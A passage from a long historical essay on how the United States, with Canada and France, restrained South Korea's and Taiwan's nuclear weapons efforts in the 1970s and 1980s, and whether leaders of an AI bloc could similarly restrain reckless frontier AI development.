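# How alliance leaders stopped allies' nuclear weapons programs, and whether they could restrain reckless AI development

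## Why an alliance leader can stop an ally's weapons program

Alliance restraint means that a bloc leader uses its relationship with an ally to stop the ally from doing something dangerous. The bloc leader is the strongest state in a group whose other members depend on it for protection or supplies. Those members are its allies, with or without a treaty. The leading examples of restraint are South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection and began work toward nuclear weapons. The United States made them stop in the 1970s and 1980s. It also tried to stop other friendly states' programs and sometimes failed, and the Soviet Union had allies to restrain too.

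Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this Cold War history. Companies and governments are building AI systems that could do harm far beyond their own borders. If most countries end up depending on one of two AI powers, those two might be able to restrain the rest as the United States restrained South Korea. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on how the nuclear cases worked. Those cases are hard to follow without some knowledge of bomb material, the treaty that governs it, and what allies fear.

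### Bomb material and the limits of the treaty

Getting the explosive material is the hardest of the three stages of making a nuclear weapon, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress. One way is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the roughly 0.7 percent found in nature. Friess, Kütt and colleagues report in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that most power reactors use uranium with up to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium usually has over 90 percent. Centrifuges can produce either. The other way is to run a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. American scientists developed reprocessing for the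 wartime bomb project and found civilian uses for it only later, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). A government can therefore buy a reprocessing plant and truthfully describe it as part of an electricity program, even though the plant can also separate plutonium for weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb once it has 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn used reactor fuel into the metal parts of a weapon, one to three weeks if it started with separated plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days if it started with plutonium metal. These estimates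 assume that the state already has the necessary plants and has tested every other part of the device. A country with used fuel but no way to reprocess it would need much longer than one to three months, which is why the sale of a single reprocessing plant could become a diplomatic crisis.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 closes part of this gap. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA tries to detect diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. But the treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, and Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. A member may also withdraw if it judges that its supreme interests are in danger. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that a state can honor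 all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon. Keeping the means to build a weapon quickly, without deciding to build one, is called hedging.

Safeguards inspectors can alert other governments to a weapons program, and the risk of exposure may deter a government from starting one, but inspectors have no power to stop a government that will accept the consequences. For decades they also looked mainly at the sites that governments chose to declare. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states may decline. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports that 137 states had both this protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that year. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material in the country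 remained in peaceful use.

### India's test

The White House did little to help the treaty in its first years. In February 1969, while seeking ratification at home, President Richard Nixon ordered that there be no "arm twisting" to get other countries to follow. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses declassified records to show that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify. The aim was to keep China uncertain about Japan's intentions.

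On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium almost certainly came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, according to American officials' *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group*, published by the Office of the Historian. India had never joined the NPT. Five days after the test, Kissinger ordered a review of American policy.

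The officials who carried it out explained their reasoning in a *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee*, also from the Office of the Historian. They feared a "chain reaction" in which perhaps ten more states would acquire some weapons capability or set off "peaceful" explosions. They thought bombs would be dangerous even in friendly hands. Every additional nuclear force gave local wars another way to escalate and raised the chances of an accident, an unauthorized launch or an irresponsible leader, and a country with its own bomb would feel freer to ignore American wishes. But they still saw a chance to act, because the likely candidates other than Israel were three to ten years from a first test and only a few countries sold the key materials and equipment. The officials also warned that heavy pressure might drive a customer to a laxer supplier or lead it to build everything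 itself.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, much of the pressure to ratify the NPT fell on friendly countries that were also nuclear customers. American officials led Italy and Japan to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on it. All three countries had ratified by mid-1976. O'Mahoney does not treat the pressure as the whole explanation, since Japan, for example, cared most about a secure fuel supply and was negotiating its own terms with the IAEA. The United States already had the means to press these countries before the test, because it was selling them reactors and fuel, but the test made it more willing to do so.

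The suppliers also formed what diplomats called the London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to set common rules for exports. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which led the United States to renegotiate its nuclear supply agreements, according to ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test* (2015), an oral history from American diplomats.

### The alliance dilemma

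The political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* describes a problem for an alliance leader that wants to press an ally. The main thing the leader offers is a security guarantee, a promise to defend the ally, in some cases with nuclear weapons. If the promise is very strong, the ally may push its quarrels further than it would dare to alone and pull the leader into an unwanted war, a risk Snyder called entrapment. If the promise is weak, the ally starts to fear abandonment, meaning that the leader will fail or refuse to defend it, and may build its own nuclear weapons in response. Snyder thought the dilemma was less severe in a world with two great powers than in one with several.

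Allies can reasonably fear that their protector would abandon them in a nuclear crisis, since an American president might not risk the destruction of Chicago to defend Seoul or Bonn. Written guarantees tend to be vague on this point, and no court can enforce them. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) therefore argues that allies pay more attention to the conventional troops their protector stations on their soil than to its promises. Soldiers can help win a battle, and their deaths would make it hard for the leader to stay out. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch was asked how many British troops France needed. He answered that a single private would do and that "we would take good care that he was killed." Troops also restrain the ally, because joint planning lets the leader see what the ally's army is doing. On this account, a large, unexpected troop withdrawal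 is the event most likely to start a weapons program.

An American security guarantee does not reliably predict whether an ally will seek nuclear weapons. Of the thirty or so states that have at least considered them since 1945, Lanoszka counts more than half as aligned with the United States, but many other American allies that were just as dependent never tried to get them. Some programs may have been bluffs meant to frighten the protector into offering better terms, though Lanoszka doubts that this explains much, because a signal strong enough to worry an ally may also provoke an enemy.

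### What a leader can use

A leader that discovers an ally's weapons program can threaten to withdraw its troops or end its security guarantee. It can also exploit the ally's dependence on its market, loans, aid, reactors or fuel. Lanoszka considers this economic and technological dependence the leader's best tool, especially when the ally needs nuclear power for its own growth. Sanctions may work better than their reputation suggests, because the states with the most to lose never start a program, which makes the successes hard to see. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that American sanctions since the late 1970s had not halted programs already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred states from starting them. The poor reputation is still partly deserved, since nationalism stiffens resistance and a government that starts a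 weapons program has probably already taken punishment into account.

Refusing to sell nuclear technology works badly if another country will sell it, so the leader needs influence over other suppliers. Supplier cooperation, an agreement among sellers to refuse a given buyer, can matter as much as anything the leader does alone. The 1974 review in the Office of the Historian's collection recommended approaching Japan, Belgium, West Germany and France to keep Pakistan from getting a reprocessing plant.

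The remaining tool is inspection, because a promise to stop gives little assurance if nobody can check it. Besides the IAEA's inspectors, a leader often has its own people in the country, with soldiers on its bases and scientists and intelligence officers at its embassy. Lanoszka considers embassies better than bases for watching a nuclear program.

Stopping a program is harder than preventing one. By the time the leader finds out, the ally has decided that the guarantee is not good enough, and the cause of its doubt, such as a tight budget or a new friendship with the ally's enemy, may remain. The leader's resolve also varies. The United States pressed Taiwan partly because it wanted better relations with China, but in other cases its wider aims discouraged pressure. A leader with many dealings with an ally can make more threats but also has more to lose. O'Mahoney suggests this as a reason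 Canada could be blunter than the United States.

If an ally seeks the bomb because it fears abandonment, threatening to end its protection should make the problem worse. Lanoszka thinks it does, even when the leader offers to stay if the program ends. He adds that the threat is hard to believe, because breaking a treaty is slow and would alarm every other ally. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, reads the West German case differently and concludes that guarantees may not be enough, so a protector may also need to threaten to leave. The two views may be compatible. An ally that loses its protector before it has a bomb would face its enemy alone for the years it takes to build one. A threat could therefore deepen the ally's fear and still change its decision, provided that giving up the program really does restore the protection. This condition is demanding because the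 ally must believe both the threat and the promise.

### The question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them on large amounts of compute, meaning advanced chips and the data centers that house them. The next generations of these models could be dangerous enough to jeopardize public safety, according to work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a survey of 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. National borders offer little protection, because someone could use a model made in one country to attack computer networks in another or to help design a weapon, and a system that escaped its developers' control could spread over the internet. Reckless development means training or deploying frontier AI without adequate safeguards against such harms beyond the developer's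 borders. A government might do this without hostile intent, simply because it is in a hurry.

In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*, who adds that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to depend less on both. The nuclear cases might support the claim that two blocs would be safer than many independent AI powers. In a two-bloc world, most AI powers would rely on the United States or China for military protection, chips or access to models. If one of them began a reckless project, the bloc's leader would have a reason to object, because the harm could reach the leader too, and would have something to withhold. In a multipolar world, several states would have their own compute and defenses, so no leader would have this leverage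 over a reckless one. The claim does not cover recklessness by the bloc leaders themselves.

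## South Korea's reprocessing plant, 1970 to the present

South Korea depended on the United States more than almost any other ally did. American-led forces had driven the North Korean army out of the country in the Korean War. In the 1960s South Korea hosted more than 50,000 American soldiers as well as American tactical nuclear weapons, and American officers commanded its army even in peacetime. Yet Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled since a coup in 1961, started a nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s and hid it from the Americans.

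### The withdrawal of 1970

Park had been losing confidence in American protection since January 1968, when North Korean commandos tried to kill him at the Blue House, the presidential residence. Days later North Korea seized an American naval ship, the *Pueblo*, and its crew. President Lyndon Johnson was reluctant to retaliate, and his envoy refused to promise an automatic American response to another raid. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane the next year, President Nixon did not strike back either.

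About 50,000 South Korean soldiers were fighting alongside the Americans in Vietnam, so Park's government calculated that the United States would keep its forces in Korea as long as that war lasted, according to Lanoszka. In March 1970 Nixon decided to cut them anyway, and he withdrew one of the two American infantry divisions. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents, gives the cut as 20,000 of 63,000 troops. Park called the news a "profound shock." In August Vice President Spiro Agnew made things worse by telling reporters in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years.

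The State Department's historians, in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIX, Part 1*, judge that the withdrawal did only "limited damage to bilateral goodwill." That seems too generous. In the month of Agnew's remark, Park's government set up two defense agencies and had them study whether to build nuclear weapons. No known Korean document ties this decision to the troop withdrawal, and Burr notes that records of Park's reasoning may not exist. Lanoszka bases his case on the timing and on the number of American nuclear weapons in Korea, which stayed the same while the number of soldiers fell by a third. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, put more weight on Nixon's opening to China in 1971, made without consulting South Korea. The opening came too late to explain the agencies set up in 1970, but it may help explain why a study became a program by 1972.

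The program, later called Project 890, was small and badly run. Hayes and Moon draw on a CIA assessment from June 1978, released in 2005. Until late 1974, one physicist did all the weapon design work with help from an explosives technician. Park then authorized a larger effort, and about fifty scientists and technicians joined the warhead team, but the CIA's analysts thought they made little progress. The analysts also found that nobody in the South Korean government had ever written a study of the arguments for and against having the bomb.

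### The French plant

South Korea needed plutonium as well as a good weapon design. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes a plan to get it in two stages. South Korea would first buy CANDU power reactors and an NRX research reactor from Canada. The plutonium for India's test had come from an NRX-type reactor. South Korea would then buy French technology for reprocessing the reactors' fuel. The Canadian reactors ran on natural uranium, so South Korea would not need enriched fuel from the United States, which forbade reprocessing without its consent.

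*The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces the French deal through Korean archives. South Korean officials first approached American and Japanese companies, in January 1972, but the United States objected. In May they turned to France's atomic energy commission, which wanted nuclear exports to help pay for its own work. The two sides signed a memorandum in October 1974, and in April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. South Korea ratified the NPT that same month. In September the IAEA's board approved arrangements for inspecting the plant, so by that autumn Park's contract and the plant itself were both legal and under international safeguards.

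South Korean officials described the plant as a small training facility. In October 1975, their ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that it was too small to make weapons material. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year if it ran without interruption. That was enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs and two and a half times the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold. According to Burr, Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating."

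The plant also had no commercial purpose yet. South Korea's first power reactor, Kori-1, was not running, and American officials thought the country would not need to reprocess fuel for years, if ever. If South Korea built the plant and later left the NPT, it could already have a stock of separated plutonium, ready to be made into a weapon core in perhaps only weeks.

Separating plutonium would be dangerous even if Park never built a bomb. In the summer of 1975, State Department officials Habib, Vest and Lord warned in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that once South Korea had separated plutonium, other governments would assume that it had nuclear weapons or could get them quickly. North Korea would probably ask its own allies for the same capability, and Japan might reconsider its decision to do without nuclear weapons.

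### Detection, and the option of relying on the treaty

The American embassy in Seoul reported in July 1974 that it had a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defense planners wanted nuclear weapons. By November an alert for Kissinger, now secretary of state, gave firmer evidence, including that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. The same month, a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In January 1975 American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years. Richard Sneider, the American ambassador in Seoul, advised his superiors to avoid "pussy-footing" and be "direct, early, and firm."

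They moved more slowly than he wanted because they first sought firmer legal ground and the support of the other suppliers. They told the South Koreans that the two countries' existing nuclear agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. Kissinger's own staff called this interpretation "tortured," but South Korea accepted it in July 1975. The veto reduced the amount of fuel the French plant could lawfully process, but it did not stop the plant, and South Korea might have found fuel elsewhere.

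That month the State Department sought Kissinger's permission to ask South Korea to cancel the contract. Kissinger, who was also national security adviser, hesitated. Lodal and Elliott, two members of his National Security Council staff, gave him two options in a memorandum, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. He could press for cancellation, or he could make no further effort and rely on South Korea's NPT obligations, IAEA safeguards and the export rules that the suppliers were then drafting.

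The United States had a reasonable case for relying on the treaty. South Korea had just ratified it and accepted the American veto, and a further demand might antagonize an ally that already doubted American protection. The suppliers' rules were also going to be weaker than what the United States wanted from South Korea. Once those rules were in force, South Korea could try to buy a similar plant from West Germany, and American officials would find it harder to object.

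But Lodal and Elliott warned that some members of Congress would see the treaty commitments as mere "paper assurances," and that South Korea's neighbors would assume it was working on a weapon whatever it had signed. They made no recommendation and were pessimistic about both courses. Even if the Koreans gave up this plant, their reasons for wanting a bomb would remain. In an earlier draft, they had complained that the State Department was treating the plant as if it could be separated from the defense relationship.

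Habib and colleagues sent Kissinger a revised request in August, arguing that Congress and the public would keep supporting the defense of South Korea only if the dispute was settled. Kissinger approved it. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, later told a South Korean visitor that an offer of American inspections did not settle the matter because the objection was to having a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country, not to the possibility that safeguards would fail.

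### The loan and the first refusals

The largest sum at stake was $249 million in financing for Kori-2, a second American power reactor. South Korea had applied to the Export-Import Bank, the US government agency that finances exports, for a $132 million loan and $117 million in credit guarantees. Thomas Rees, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bank, wrote in June 1975 that the financing would be "most inadvisable" unless South Korea committed itself not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control. This let Sneider present the loss of the loan as something Congress would do whether or not he wanted it. He could also offer American support for a reprocessing plant shared by several countries in the region. His instructions were not to encourage hopes that the plant might go to South Korea, but they did not mention that officials in Washington had no intention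 of putting it there.

Habib and colleagues expected the Koreans to agree, because cancelling would cost a few million dollars and the credits were worth far more. But on September 8 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, rejected the request, and on October 23 he told Sneider that cancellation was "impossible" at that stage. The Koreans kept bringing up Japan, which was buying a much larger French reprocessing plant and had not ratified the NPT. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw." Sneider replied to Lho that Japan was not on the demilitarized zone, the fortified strip between the two Koreas, and that China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react to a South Korean plant. His strategic point was fair, but in making it he conceded that the United States was applying different rules to two of its allies.

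By November the State Department had to decide whether to escalate. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, thought there was "an element of bluff" in the Korean position and that Park expected the Americans to back down. But they also saw that Park had somewhere else to go, since French companies were discussing the sale of two power reactors. They laid out several courses:

- The United States could accept the plant and surround it with extra controls, including American access and limits on how much plutonium South Korea could accumulate.
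- It could ask for a delay of two or three years while hinting that it understood South Korea's interest in an eventual weapons option. This was Sneider's own idea.
- It could ask for a five-year delay with no such hint.
- It could strengthen its opposition, with Canadian help, and possibly ask France to cancel the sale as well.

Sneider's idea would have given Park an easy way to retreat. Habib and Lord rejected it because it would seem to condone a Korean bomb, and they thought that would violate at least the spirit of America's own obligations under the NPT. They favored stronger opposition, with Sneider saying that the administration itself would withdraw the $249 million request. Previously he had only predicted trouble in Congress.

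Officials in the State Department's science bureau were less sure. They thought Park might only be hedging by preparing an option for later, and they questioned how far the United States could legitimately press an NPT member to give up a small plant that the treaty allowed. Other officials answered that Park's intentions mattered less than they seemed, because he needed the plant either way. On December 2 Kissinger chose stronger opposition.

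### Canada, France and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Canada was the easiest supplier to win over, since its government was still being blamed at home and abroad for India's test. It dropped the sale of the NRX research reactor at American request. Canadian diplomats believed that Park ratified the NPT largely because the sale of the CANDU power reactors depended on it. Canada then obtained a veto over reprocessing fuel from its reactors. Choi and Lee report that it finally insisted that South Korea cancel the French contract, and that it delayed signing the agreement needed for the CANDU sale.

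Settling with France was harder. In the summer of 1975 French officials told the Americans that they would not object to a Korean cancellation as long as Saint-Gobain recovered the roughly $4 million it had spent. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior French nuclear official, remarked that there was not much money in reprocessing sales. But Lodal and Elliott could find no respectable way for the United States to pay the $4 million, because Congress would think the administration was "buying them off." They concluded that either South Korea would have to pay or France would have to go without the money, which might make it less cooperative.

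However, the French government did not want to cancel the contract itself. Choi and Lee attribute this to a split in Paris. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and advanced computers and was willing to limit nuclear exports. The atomic energy commission and the political heirs of Charles de Gaulle wanted the sales and would have attacked Giscard for breaking a contract on American orders. He therefore delayed approval of the project and asked the new American president, Gerald Ford, to get the Koreans to cancel it.

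Meanwhile, the future Nuclear Suppliers Group was still negotiating its rules in London. Its seven members were the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union. Canada wanted exporters to demand inspection of every nuclear facility in a customer's country, while France wanted to require inspection only of the items sold. France and West Germany also refused to ban exports of reprocessing and enrichment technology, so the guidelines the group settled on by the end of 1975 only asked exporters to use restraint in selling it.

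These guidelines did not forbid the Korean sale. The talks probably helped more by bringing the suppliers' officials together in London while the contract was still open. American diplomats used the meetings to sound out the French and the Canadians about the sale, and Giscard could later describe holding it up as part of a common policy.

### Cancellation and reassurance

In December 1975 South Korea came under pressure from both the United States and France. Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications" if the purchase went ahead, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. *US Department of State Cable, Korean Reprocessing* (1975) records that the acting secretary of state called in Ambassador Hahm to reinforce the warning. Lanoszka quotes Sneider asking a senior official whether South Korea was ready to endanger its access to American technology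 and finance, along with a "vital partnership" in political and security matters as well as nuclear ones. Saint-Gobain's representative told a South Korean negotiator that the French president was withholding approval because he doubted that the plant's purpose was peaceful.

On January 5, 1976, Sneider cabled that he thought he could stop the program while sparing Park a "humiliating loss of face and prestige," according to the archive's summary (American Embassy Seoul, 1976). Later that month South Korea gave up the contract. HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, agreed that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow."

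Scholars disagree about why Park gave way. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reports from released Korean documents that he did so because of strong American opposition. Choi and Lee think he held out to get what he could from the Americans, then gave way when he saw that France would not deliver. Both accounts are plausible, since France's delay was partly a result of American diplomacy. But the order of events supports Choi and Lee on one point. South Korea refused twice while it faced losing the American loan but still expected to get the French plant, and it accepted when it faced losing both.

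Park also got something in return. Ford had told him in November 1974 that American troops would stay where they were, and Kissinger later stopped the Pentagon from planning changes to them. The administration offered advanced weapons, and in February and June 1976 the two countries discussed further American help with civilian nuclear power. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were cutting down a tree in the demilitarized zone. The United States sent a convoy to finish cutting it down, with bombers overhead and warships off the coast. Hayes and Moon consider such demonstrations of American commitment the main reason Park stopped. The August 1976 demonstration came too late to explain the January cancellation, but it may have affected what he did at the end of the year.

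### Whether the United States threatened to leave

Hayes and Moon write that the United States threatened to rupture the alliance. Much of the evidence for such a threat comes from interviews many years later. In a 1995 interview, a Korean source recalled that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had warned in May 1976 of a review of the "entire spectrum" of relations. The reported warning is vague, and by then South Korea had cancelled the French contract. Other accounts say that Kissinger threatened to withdraw the security guarantee, or that Philip Habib, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, threatened to reconsider the alliance and remove the American nuclear umbrella.

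Documents from the time suggest something narrower. Habib himself had assured Kissinger in November 1975 that the planned approach involved no "threats to our political and security relationship." It did include a warning that the plant would affect the two governments' ability to sustain their overall relationship, which a nervous ally could easily have heard as a threat. The British ambassador in Seoul then made a note of a conversation in which Sneider described a very tough battle. Sneider said he had orders to tell Park directly that if he went ahead, the Americans would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw their nuclear weapons from Korea.

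Lanoszka trusts this undated note more than the interviews. He concludes that no document shows an unambiguous threat to end the alliance, and that Park would not have believed such a threat because a complete American departure would have destabilized the whole region. His reading fits the available evidence best, though Burr reported in 2017 that records of some key meetings were still closed.

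The note complicates Lanoszka's broader view that economic and technological pressure mattered most, because a threat to remove nuclear weapons is a military threat even if the troops and the treaty stay. Park also had reason to take a partial withdrawal seriously, since Nixon had carried one out a few years earlier.

### Carter's withdrawal plan

South Korea continued its weapons program after giving up the French plant. Habib and colleagues had predicted in July 1975 that Park would continue it, "probably on a more covert and delayed basis," and Project 890 went on for most of 1976. Park suspended it that December after American officials told his ministers that it endangered the alliance. According to the CIA, the project's limited progress also influenced him.

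A month earlier, Americans had elected Jimmy Carter, who had promised to withdraw American forces from South Korea and disliked Park's treatment of his opponents. In January 1977 Carter ordered the American nuclear weapons there removed. In May he issued a plan to withdraw the roughly 40,000 remaining troops by 1982, beginning with at least 6,000 by late 1978. Carter also wanted Park told that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka calls this threat vacuous because Carter already planned to withdraw much of the protection Park would lose.

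Park's interest appears to have revived. In the month Carter was elected, he told his economic adviser to develop the nuclear industry on a full scale "without making much noise," and in December his government set up a new institute for research on reprocessing and reactor fuel. Work on missiles, suspended along with the rest of Project 890, resumed in September 1977. Sneider also found that some Koreans did not understand the protection they already had. One nuclear scientist suggested that the United States extend to South Korea the nuclear umbrella it gave Japan, although it had done so long before.

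In June 1978, CIA analysts found no evidence that South Korea was designing or building a weapon, stockpiling bomb material, or trying to acquire enrichment or reprocessing capabilities. They did find that nuclear researchers wanted to keep the weapons option open while obeying American wishes about their work. The analysts thought future decisions would depend above all on how reliable American protection looked. Carter was making that protection look less reliable.

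Congress, the military and Carter's own advisers opposed his plan to withdraw US troops. Carter still told Park in Seoul on June 30, 1979, that he could not promise to freeze troop levels, according to a transcript described in The Korea Times' *Declassified dossier sheds light on Seoul-Washington rift over USFK in 1979* (2021). He eventually dropped the plan. Park was assassinated in October 1979.

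In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had carried out plutonium and uranium enrichment experiments without declaring them to the IAEA. Lanoszka traces these safeguards violations to the 1980s, after Park's death, and takes them as evidence that the program was never Park's alone. The experiments involved far too little material for a bomb, but some stayed hidden for about two decades in a country with IAEA inspectors, American bases and a large American embassy. According to Time's *Radioactive Slips*, Kim Chul, who had led the reprocessing project of the 1970s, told a reporter, "We should own that technology," and kept the project's blueprints on a shelf in his study.

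### The talks of 2025 and 2026

South Korea has continued to seek that technology, now openly. For years it sought American consent to pyroprocessing, a way of treating used fuel that does not separate pure plutonium. According to Park, Pomper and Scheinman, its officials argued that this should not count as reprocessing. In a new 2015 agreement, the United States accepted research on pyroprocessing and allowed South Korea to send used fuel abroad for reprocessing (Park Robyug, *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, 2025). Choi and Lee write that the agreement also opened the way to enriching uranium up to 20 percent. South Korea still needs American consent for much of this work.

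In October 2025, Presidents Lee Jae-myung and Donald Trump agreed to widen South Korea's rights to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, and also agreed on nuclear-powered submarines. Formal negotiations opened on June 2, 2026 (Park Ji-won, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July, the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were struggling and moving much more slowly than expected, according to a Korean-language column (유, 2026, *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*). In September, the two governments were still discussing how to revise the 2015 agreement (The Korea Times, 2026, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*).

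South Korea's old complaint about being treated worse than Japan has also returned, this time with Saudi Arabia as the comparison. In July 2026 the United States showed it was willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment for civilian power. In The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), South Korean editors asked why an established ally should get less.

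American leverage has changed more than the arguments have. In 1975 South Korea needed American credit to buy its second reactor. It now exports nuclear technology, and an American official visiting in October 2026 called its companies' participation in the expansion of nuclear power "almost mandatory" (Park Ji-won, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). The official also said the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad. More American fuel would weaken the commercial case for South Korea to enrich its own, but a threat to withhold nuclear cooperation would now hurt American plans as well.

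Opinion polls in the 2020s have generally found that a majority of South Koreans, often around 70 percent, favor a South Korean bomb. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (2026). Estimates from 2016 and 2017 put the time South Korea would need to produce a nuclear device at between six months and a year and a half.

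Fifty years after the cancellation, South Korea still has no nuclear weapons and no reprocessing plant of the kind it tried to buy. But the United States has had to keep renewing the bargain with troops, reassurances and gradual concessions on civilian technology. South Korea would also be much harder to stop today than it was in 1975.

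## Taiwan's repeated attempts and US inspections, 1966 to 1988

Taiwan spent more than twenty years trying to acquire the means to make a bomb, whereas South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant after months of argument over a single contract. American officials repeatedly confronted Taiwan's government, which called itself the Republic of China, about these efforts. The government had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and relied on a defense treaty with the United States to hold the island. The treaty had already ended when American pressure closed the program in 1988.

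### After China's first test

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, and his commanders doubted that American nuclear forces would keep deterring an attack from the mainland. In 1966 Chiang started a secret seven-year project to do the preparatory technical work for a bomb, as Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* (2025). The Chungshan institute, a research center under the Defense Ministry, ran the project. A CIA estimate directly linked the institute's founding to the Chinese test, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*.

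In June 1966 a history professor with contacts in Taiwan's security bureaucracy told the US embassy that Chiang was driving the effort to build a bomb, and had pressed on even though a vice minister of defense thought it impractical. Burr's *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999) includes the embassy's report.

The Defense Ministry wanted to buy a reactor, a reprocessing plant, and a heavy water plant all at once from Siemens, a West German company. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. In 1967 the physicist Wu Ta-you reviewed the plan for Chiang. Wu (1988) recalled in *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* that Siemens had estimated the cost at $120 million, when Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves came to a few tens of millions. Wu advised building only the reactor, under international safeguards and civilian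 management, because a plutonium plant run by the same institute as a rocket program would make other governments suspect a bomb. Chiang accepted the advice, and people at the Chungshan institute began calling Wu a national traitor.

The US embassy in Taipei wanted to block the sale of the Siemens reactor, but State Department officials in Washington replied in March 1967 that possible weapons research was irrelevant. They thought the United States could not oppose the sale in good faith as long as the contract included IAEA safeguards.

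### The Canadian reactor and INER

In 1969 Taiwan instead bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model as India's CIRUS reactor. According to Wu, its output was 40 megawatts, too little to generate electricity. The reactor went to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), an officially civilian laboratory that the military controlled, and began operating in April 1973. Two months earlier the American embassy had reported that Taiwan treated the reactor as a military secret, that an admiral was in charge of it, and that people were commenting on its lack of a research program.

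INER also used equipment from the United States, France, West Germany and elsewhere to build small versions of the other plants a weapons program needs: a plutonium chemistry laboratory, a reprocessing facility known as the "hot lab," and a fuel plant that could produce twice as much fuel as the reactor used. Taiwan bought about 100 metric tons of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974, according to research by David Albright and Corey Gay summarized in the Taipei Times (1999).

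Victor Cheng, a senior official of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, told American officials that the hot lab would yield about 300 grams of plutonium a year. The embassy had heard only a few grams. Even at 300 grams a year, the lab would have needed more than 25 years to reach the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold. The lab was valuable because chemists could learn reprocessing there, and a larger plant could come later.

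Some American officials found the program hard to take seriously. In March 1971, Shoesmith, the State Department's country director for Taiwan, agreed with a colleague at the embassy that they could "take comfort" in the program's inefficiency (Shoesmith 1971).

### The estimate of November 1972

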